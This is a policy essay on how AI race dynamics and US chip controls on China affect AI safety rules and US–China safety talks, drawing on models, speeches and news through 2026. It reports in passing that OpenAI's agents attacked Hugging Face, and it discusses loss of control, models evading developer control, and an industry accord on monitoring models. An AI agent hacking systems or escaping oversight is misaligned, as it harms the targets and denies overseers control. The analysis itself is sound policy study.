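*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how a lead affects caution in an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the first system matters. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

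A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can just overtake it with a safety level slightly below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore try to overtake if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The safest choice that still lets the leader win is

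s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. A leader with no lead chooses no safety at all, and one whose lead is at least as large as e can be completely safe.

The result supports the first step of Amodei's argument, but enmity matters as much as the lead. If the lead (Δ) is 0.4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.5 but also raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.625, and the chance of disaster rises to 37.5 percent.

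This is one reason to separate the controls from how officials talk about them. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks "an aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. Stan reports that after the September essay, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony", although Amodei does not speak for the government. Neither reaction shows how much of the enmity between the two countries the chip rules have caused, and much of it has other sources.

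The model leaves out risks and incentives that matter in practice. In the model, the race ends with the first system, so a second team's system cannot cause a disaster. The leader also gains nothing from winning by a larger margin, so it always uses its whole lead for safety, or as much as it needs to make its system perfectly safe. Real companies and governments can use a larger lead to gain customers, money or military power.

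### Will the leader spend its lead?

American policymakers have shown little interest in using the lead to make time for safety work. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow down because the United States has to keep its advantage, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way will oppose giving up even part of the lead.

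Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China will keep people from ever calling a lead large enough. Amodei's phrase "as large as possible" also doesn't specify when the country should stop adding to its lead and start using it.

One solution is to decide in advance what would trigger a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest thresholds for when automated AI research becomes likely to create severe risks. Past a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They also want to extend the lead over China to buy time for managing risks. A trigger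 tied to danger would be easier to defend than one tied to the lead, because officials could not postpone it merely by pointing to China. But officials could still ignore it, and Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI research outweigh the drawbacks.

Anthropic's conduct offers mixed evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

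This fits the claim that close rivals discourage caution, since a company known for its concern about safety decided that it could not stop while competitors were close behind. It also shows that a promise to use a lead for safety work is easy to weaken. Anthropic can judge for itself what counts as significant. The competitor may also be American, in which case chip controls on China will not give Anthropic the lead it wants.

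The Hugging Face attack happened while the United States was ahead of China. American developers compete most directly with each other, and a longer national lead does not relieve that pressure. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, but he acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. On this view, a lead over China makes an American slowdown possible but does not bring one about by itself.

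In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer that races ahead to gain time for safety work later makes its competitors hurry, and it also speeds up Chinese developers if they learn from American models.

The best example of a lead buying time is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. In April 2026 the company gave only selected partners access so that they could fix their software first. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese developers to match the model's capabilities about half a year after its release, so the lead gave defenders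 several months. Anthropic provided this time without slowing research, because it only had to limit who could use the model. But the extra time did not help anyone solve the harder problem of keeping a more capable model under control.

### What the follower does

A country that falls behind may take more risks to catch up. This would explain the poor results of Chinese models on safety tests at least as well as the claim that close races make everyone careless does. Chinese developers may instead have less experience with safety work or face less public pressure.

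Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches human abilities across most fields, would increase the risk of catastrophe and leave safety researchers less time. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, countries have a reason to race, but a rival that expects to lose also has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

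Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, applies this to the American lead. A large lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and he cites a warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI could move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

These objections count most against a policy of racing. Someone can support chip controls and still want American developers to slow down, as Amodei does, and Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. A trailing country with few chips is also less able to build the most dangerous systems, even if it is reckless. The objection about a preventive attack is harder to answer, because the danger grows with the lead, which the controls are meant to increase. An American slowdown visible to China would reduce that danger, but only if Beijing believed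 it was real.

If Chinese developers build an equally dangerous model half a year later with weaker safeguards, American caution will only have postponed the accident. The extra time has to produce work that also protects people from other developers' models, because making only one company's model safer does much less. Security fixes do this, as with Mythos Preview, and so do safety methods that Chinese developers choose to adopt. Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods.

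### How soon the danger comes

The value of a lead also depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. In 2025, Amodei expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He accepted that China's chip industry would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but considered that almost irrelevant. If the critical period comes around 2040, however, the lead may be gone by then, and the controls may have encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

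*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) explains how much American policy depends on this question. Sprinters believe that AGI is close and that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread gradually from sector to sector, and skeptics compare the excitement to the dot-com bubble. Webster advises the government to prepare for a marathon and stay flexible.

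The skeptics' position has become much harder to defend since he wrote in August 2025. Fist and colleagues now describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, and companies report that their models speed up the development of new ones. The choice between sprint and marathon is still open. Fist and colleagues say it is unclear how much fully automated AI research would speed up progress. The Cipher Brief argues that no single threshold in AI gives a country a decisive advantage. If so, there may be no particular moment to save a lead for.

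If the danger is very close, new chip controls will come too late to do much. Chinese developers will keep the chips they already have, and companies that rent compute abroad can continue until February 2027 under the Remote Access Rule's transition period. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, the time available for safety work depends almost entirely on the existing lead. New controls are most useful for safety if the danger is a few years away, which is long enough for a chip shortage to hold China back but too soon for Huawei to end that shortage.

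## Does the contest with China weaken safety rules inside the United States?

Competition with China gives opponents of AI safety rules a powerful argument, but it is hard to find an American rule that failed mainly because of it. Opponents argue that in a race, anything that slows American companies helps Chinese ones. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). This argument applies to almost any safety rule, however serious the danger it addresses, because testing, reporting and security all take time or money.

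Chip controls mostly avoid the objection that regulation slows the United States in its race with China, because they slow China. An official who judges AI policy only by its effect on that race can therefore support strict chip controls and oppose every safety rule at home.

Politicians often mention China when they oppose a rule, but they might have opposed it anyway. Better evidence of whether China changed their position comes from what they wanted before China became part of the debate, what other reasons they gave, and how people equally worried about China behaved.

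### Abiri's argument

"Mutually Assured Deregulation", a paper by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes the case for deregulation in detail. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of putting off safety rules until a country has won the AI race. He accepts that countries compete but questions whether dropping safety rules would make a competing country any safer. The paper's title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers could each destroy the other. In Abiri's version, each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, and both end up exposed to dangerous AI.

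For the policy to make sense, he argues, three things must be true:

1. Faster development without safety rules would produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly close.
2. Safety rules slow companies enough to matter in the race.
3. Reaching the most advanced AI first adds more to a country's security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri rejects all three, although he only needs to be right about one.

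Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models caught up as evidence against a lasting American lead. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

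These tests exaggerate the change. Once the best models get nearly every question right, the gap between their scores has to be small, even if the models differ in other ways. The American lead of roughly half a year in late 2026 suggests that Chinese developers soon match each advance but that American developers keep making new ones. Even so, Abiri is right to criticize the policy of waiting to regulate until the lead is secure, because a government that follows it may never regulate if the lead never grows beyond a few months.

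Abiri's evidence on the burden of rules comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time for authorisation by 40 percent with a sandbox, a scheme in which firms test new products under supervision. Median review times for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines. As a counterexample, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law that he says raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

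The sandbox and the drug reforms made existing regulation faster, so they don't show that a regulated industry moves faster than an unregulated one. The British regulator may also have admitted firms that would have done well anyway. In the survey that Abiri presents as early evidence about AI regulation, the 57 percent of institutional investors who valued clear rules were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

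A more relevant example comes from China, where Baidu held back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri cites this against the claim by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that China would "obviously not" restrain its own companies. But the example also supports Sacks's side, because a six-month review in the United States would use up almost the entire American lead. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models passed the review within weeks once companies knew what documents to submit.

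A safety rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If every American model had to wait four weeks for testing, the lead in released models would shrink once, by about a seventh. The delays would not add up, because work on the next model could continue during testing. A rule that made American research 10 percent slower would instead shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in about five and a half years, if Chinese developers kept their speed. Laws that only require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents should do very little to delay releases or slow research.

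Abiri's answer to the claim about security has held up best. He borrows a timetable from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, in which disinformation and cyberattacks come first, then help with biological weapons, and finally AI that nobody can control. He argues that deregulation removes the tools for dealing with each threat, such as labels that show where an image came from, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests before release. Abiri also addresses the view that democracies must build the most advanced AI first to ensure it has good values. He replies that a country that wins without proper security will soon lose its model to people who copy and modify it.

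Some of his evidence for this is weak. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked, but Meta published them. His discussion of loss of control relies partly on *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario. American rules also cannot make Chinese models safer. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports his main point, because America's lead over China did not prevent it.

Abiri describes his contribution as diagnostic and only outlines a remedy: liability for online platforms, international coordination on biosecurity, and controls on the most advanced systems before companies deploy them. He does not argue for any particular law.

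### Where officials and companies cited China

Vice President JD Vance attacked safety rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He told other governments that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in International Business Times' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech*. He warned them against working with authoritarian regimes. He also refused to sign a pledge on responsible AI that more than 60 countries had signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Largely Cheers Trump Hands Off Approach to AI* (2025).

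The contest with China gave the Trump administration another reason for a policy it had already chosen. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, as the Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform. The party said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and did not mention China in that passage. A week after the repeal, as DeepSeek's R1 was causing alarm, Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies.

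In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Four months earlier, Broadband Breakfast had reported that members of both parties wanted to write the institute into law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so his main target was regulation rather than China. National security also gave the department a reason to keep the institute, whose new tasks included testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

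The attempt to override state AI laws is a better test, because supporters relied heavily on the argument about competition with China and Congress had to vote. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without the ban, but this argument was not enough to save it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, who supported the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise had failed.

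Complying with many different state laws is expensive, which gave companies a reason to support the ban that was unrelated to China. Google had asked for federal law to replace state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI had complained of a "patchwork". In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order, which did not need Congress's approval. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again appealed to the race with America's adversaries.

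Technology companies also cite China when the dispute has little to do with safety. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. International Business Times reported that in March 2025 OpenAI told the government that America would lose to China if AI developers could not train on copyrighted material, and Meta, which was then publishing open-source models, claimed that winning required them. Companies that use the same argument against competition law and copyright would probably oppose costly safety rules even without a Chinese rival.

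The industry's campaign spending supports the same conclusion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund opposed policies that it thought would let China get ahead, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Anthropic takes a harder line on China than most AI companies, so worry about China cannot explain which side the donors chose.

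By his own account, China was a major reason Trump refused to slow AI down in September 2026. Several rival chief executives had just backed Amodei's essay, and employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Trump answered that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He later said the country would not put on "brakes", and on 29 September he promised to "never stifle" the technology.

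Trump also gave reasons for not slowing down that would apply even if China had no AI industry. In Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax". Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and claimed that AI companies feared lawsuits over damage done by their products.

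The China argument would matter more to an official who accepted that AI is dangerous. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", but he also did not want the United States to lose its edge. For someone with both concerns, competition may still leave room for safety measures, but it is a reason to prefer mild ones.

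### Safety measures that passed anyway

States have passed binding AI laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass those in California, New York and Illinois. He calls them transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. California's law lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks companies must address.

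The China argument didn't stop state legislators, perhaps partly because they do not run foreign policy. A bill's strictness seems to have mattered more. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding safety bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

National-security language probably did more to advance federal measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the review of frontier models, the most capable available. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Amodei wrote that the model had shown AI to be a tool of "national strategic consequence", and he welcomed the order as a step towards a larger role for government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported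 that he wanted it to go further and require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Also in June, the government used export law against two of Anthropic's models.

Three months later Trump signed a safety accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four layers of checks:

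1. It monitors its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring and other controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers more than traditional national-security threats. The companies agreed to monitor models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and for "alignment", which usually means whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. They also addressed one form of loss of control by promising that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (text printed in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

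The recent attacks by AI agents explain this promise better than competition with China does. The signatories said the controls were needed to build trust with customers and the public.

Anthropic had proposed much stricter rules in June, which Amodei compared to the way the United States regulates aircraft.

| | White House accord | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Mandatory above a compute threshold |
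| Outside evaluator | Independent auditor or evaluator | Government agency, or private body that the government authorizes and inspects |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, alignment, unintended hacking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research |
| If a model is too dangerous | The company fixes the problem | The government can block its release |

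Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing, so six companies could pass six different audits. None of its four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training. These mild terms may explain why the signatories include both Amodei, who wants binding rules, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had dismissed the risks as overblown. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

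Trump made clear he was not planning such a law. Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies' "self-policing". Earlier the same day, he had rejected calls for guardrails. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that he also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. He thus accepted safety measures as long as they did not limit what companies could build. Competition with China could explain that condition, but so could his general dislike of regulation.

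He also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order probably explains why BIS used "super intelligence" in its November press release on chips.

CAISI's work shows both what treating AI safety as a national-security matter can achieve and what it tends to leave out. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was much easier to misuse than American models. That result was useful for safety, and it also suited officials who wanted to show that Chinese AI was worse. But CAISI tests American models too. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

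CAISI could do this work under an administration hostile to safety regulation because security flaws matter even to people who doubt long-term risks. Loss of control is harder to present as a threat from a foreign enemy, so officials who look mainly for foreign threats may give it less attention. The September accord suggests that they take it more seriously after an accident. If so, rules on loss of control will tend to come only after an accident, which is especially dangerous if the first serious one cannot be reversed.

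### Does talk of China change public support?

The China argument could also weaken safety rules by reducing public support for them. AI had become an election issue by the autumn of 2026, and the Associated Press reported rising opposition to data centres in both parties, mainly over farmland, water and electricity bills. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety. These signs suggest that politicians can support safety rules without losing votes, but they don't show how voters respond to warnings that the rules would help China.

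Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that gives Americans different messages about China and then measures their support for domestic AI safety rules, though one may well exist. In a similar experiment, reported in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave groups in a survey of 2,000 Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China, including on common safety standards. They did not ask about rules for American companies.

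Ordinary surveys cannot fill this gap. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked people how likely an AI arms race between the United States and China was to cause a military conflict in the next decade or two, and how badly losing an AI race might affect society. The answers can show how worried people are about China but not whether they want more or fewer rules, because someone who fears an arms race might want fewer rules to win it or more rules to prevent an accident.

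An experiment could separate these reactions by asking three groups about the same rule, such as mandatory testing before release. The first group would read only a description of the rule. The second would also read that the rule might help China catch up, and the third would read the description and that the rule would protect American models from Chinese spies. If support was lower in the second group than in the first, and higher in the third, the effect of competition on safety rules would depend largely on whether supporters or opponents of the rules brought up China first.

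## Do the chip controls help or hinder an AI safety agreement with China?

The United States and China have discussed AI safety despite the chip controls, but the controls have not visibly won any Chinese concessions on it. So far the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Their leaders have said that people should keep control of nuclear weapons and of AI. These commitments do not limit what either country may build. People who want a stronger agreement disagree over whether the controls give China a reason to sign one or to distrust the offer.

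### Chips as leverage

Some supporters of the controls think China will accept limits on AI only if it expects to lose a race without limits. They argue that if both countries had the same compute, China would have a good chance of winning and little reason to stop. They want the United States to keep its advantage until it can trade part of it away in a treaty, as states do with weapons in arms control. They add that the controls already damaged diplomacy in 2022, so lifting them now would give up the advantage without restoring trust.

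Critics answer that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that the United States already has plenty of leverage. They think a government can regain some trust by withdrawing a hostile measure, but will still be trusted less than if it had never taken the measure. They also point out that neither Biden nor Trump introduced chip controls to negotiate a pause in AI development.

A made-up example helps separate the two claims. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country and losing is worth nothing, and there is a 20 percent chance that racing ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the countries are evenly matched, each can expect 40 from racing. An agreement that removed the danger and shared the benefits equally would give each 50, so both should sign. This casts doubt on the idea that China would have no reason to agree if it had as many chips as the United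 States.

If chip controls raise the American chance of winning to 70 percent, racing is worth 56 to the United States and 24 to China. China then has more to gain from an equal agreement than before, but the United States would do worse under one than by racing, so it should hold out for more than 56. The total gain from avoiding disaster is still 20, but the controls have changed the terms on which the two sides could agree.

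Leverage can make a deal possible if China overestimates its chances. If each country thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects 52 from racing, and no division of the agreement's 100 gives both that much. A shortage of chips might persuade Beijing to lower its estimate. But mistrust can rule out a deal. If the two governments fear cheating so much that they value the agreement at less than 80 in total, at least one of them will prefer to race. The same happens if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

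President Trump's remarks after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping fit the American half of this example. He told reporters that the United States led by at least a year, nearly twice the usual estimate. That lead was supposed to bring China into negotiations, but Trump treated it as a reason to offer China little. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

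Leverage also helps AI safety only if negotiators use it for that. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, it asked for money but not for any Chinese safety commitment. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a repost of news reports, reports that Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

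AI safety has to compete with other American demands. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Washington also wants China to buy more farm goods, ease its restrictions on rare-earth minerals and release two detained Americans. The rare earths give Beijing leverage of its own, since American industry needs them. If Washington ever trades chips for something, it may well put minerals ahead of safety rules.

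The chip controls may also be losing their value as leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from a London think tank, argues that hardware controls alone won't hold China back because of smuggling, more efficient models, and the growing importance of widespread AI adoption. The comment concerns competition with China and does not discuss a safety treaty, but a control that becomes less effective also gives Washington less leverage in a negotiation. The high prices that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled Nvidia chips suggest that the controls still provide substantial leverage in 2026. If that leverage is shrinking, Washington should trade the controls for an agreement soon.

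Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, come close to this conclusion. They accept that the controls have slowed China down but argue that this only postpones China getting very powerful AI. They want the United States to compete and negotiate at the same time, before China turns its full industrial strength to AI. They think that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. However, China would still need enough chips to fill it.

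They therefore mostly advise the US to reassure China. American officials should make clear that they do not intend to use AI to destabilise the Chinese government, and could pay for work that benefits everyone, such as fixing security flaws in widely used open-source software. The US could do this while keeping its chip controls, but it would be hard to reassure China while giving speeches about dominance.

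### Controls as a source of mistrust

The opposing argument is that, because of the controls, Beijing sees American talk of AI safety as a cover for containment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, traces the controls partly to the safety movement. According to the essay, researchers worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists, had proposed restricting compute, and around 2021 and 2022 that general idea became a policy aimed at China. A Chinese official who knows this history has some reason to suspect the next American safety proposal.

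The essay argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime, because no rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies. That reason is hard to dispute, but "blocked" is too strong. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened the chip rules. As the essay notes, China presented a network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, a month after the AI Diffusion Rule. China also signed that summit's pledge on responsible AI, which the United States refused to sign.

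Zilan Qian argues more narrowly in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that calling the controls "safety" makes cooperation harder, because it means asking Chinese researchers to regard a measure against their own country as a common good. She describes American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls and assumed that their listeners would approve, or even help. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by a supporter of the controls, summarises her argument.

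The reply concedes most of this but still classes the controls as a safety measure, arguing that they reduce the number of people who can build dangerous AI. It warns against forgetting that the controls also determine who those people are. Researchers who agree that few people should have the most powerful systems may still disagree about which country should have them.

It also suggests a division of labour. The government and the think tank RAND can work on controls, while organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, talk to Chinese developers. Trust could then grow between people who have nothing to do with chips. That separation is already incomplete. Anthropic lobbies for strict controls and also hopes Chinese developers will copy its safety methods, and RAND has published advice on engaging with China.

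Evidence that the controls also discredit Chinese safety researchers at home is harder to find. Qian's stories, at least as the reply retells them, are about how Americans behave. Data on joint research doesn't settle the question either. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has supplied more co-authors to American AI safety researchers than any other foreign country since 2017. But it leaves out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024, so almost all its data predates the controls.

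Some Chinese scientists have continued to speak publicly about AI safety. In September 2024, nearly two years after the first chip rule, Chinese and Western academics met in Venice and named ways of checking claims about AI systems as a possible area for cooperation. The Chinese academics' attendance doesn't show how much influence they have in Beijing.

### Controls and talks since 2022

If mistrust caused by the chip controls were the deciding factor, official talks should stop when the United States tightens the controls and resume when it relaxes them. If the leverage they give the United States mattered most, China should make concessions after a tightening or offer them in return for chips.

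| Date | Chip controls | Official US–China contacts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule | None |
| October–November 2023 | Rules tightened | Biden and Xi discuss AI at a summit for the first time |
| May 2024 | No major change | Dialogue on AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | No major change until December, when rules tighten | Leaders agree that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
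| January–April 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, H20 exports stopped | No new agreement |
| July 2025–January 2026 | H20 sales allowed, then H200 sales | No new agreement |
| September 2026 | No major change | Agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Remote Access Rule takes effect on the 19th | Trump and Xi meet on the 19th |

The timing of the agreements fits neither argument consistently. The nuclear statement followed two years of tightening, which fits the leverage argument, but the September 2026 agreement came eight months after the United States opened H200 sales, as the mistrust argument would predict. The United States also both tightened and relaxed its rules in the nearly two years between the agreements.

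The timing of leaders' summits explains the contacts at least as well as the chip rules do. The first discussion, the nuclear statement and the September agreement all came at or around summits. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September talks on AI were part of trade negotiations. According to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them. When the same people negotiate over tariffs and AI accidents, they can more easily trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, but each side also has more reason to suspect the other of using safety to gain a commercial advantage.

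The United States also got a new president in the same period, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack may have done more to produce an incident channel two months later than anything that happened with chips. The controls have also been in force since October 2022, so nobody can compare these talks with talks held without them.

Influence may also run the other way, with summits restraining the controls. HeadTopics reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits and did not want to offend China just before his visit. The Remote Access Rule still came out a few days before the meeting. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a former Biden adviser on China, attributed the release to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. If he is right, the timing had little to do with AI talks.

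The next round of talks is a better test than any earlier round. On 10 November, before BIS issued the rule, Bessent confirmed that preparations had begun, and United Daily News gave the date of the talks as 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of the round by early December. If China cancelled it and cited the rule, that would be the first clear example supporting the mistrust argument.

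### What the two summits produced

The United States and China left the September summit intending to warn each other about accidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that American officials announced the plan before the leaders met and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The number of AI meetings held so far is also uncertain. United Daily News calls the September talks the first AI dialogue, but the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department.

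In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda in which he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" but gave no details or timetable. The ministry's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

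Only Bessent has reported the most specific result of the talks. He told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. If the agreement is real, it goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

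It is also much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. A commander who approves only the operation may have no influence on which targets the software later picks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

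The controls did not prevent the meeting, although the Remote Access Rule took effect the same day. A weaker form of the mistrust argument, that the controls keep the talks shallow, fits what happened. But Trump's views explain the lack of depth just as well. During the same trip he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

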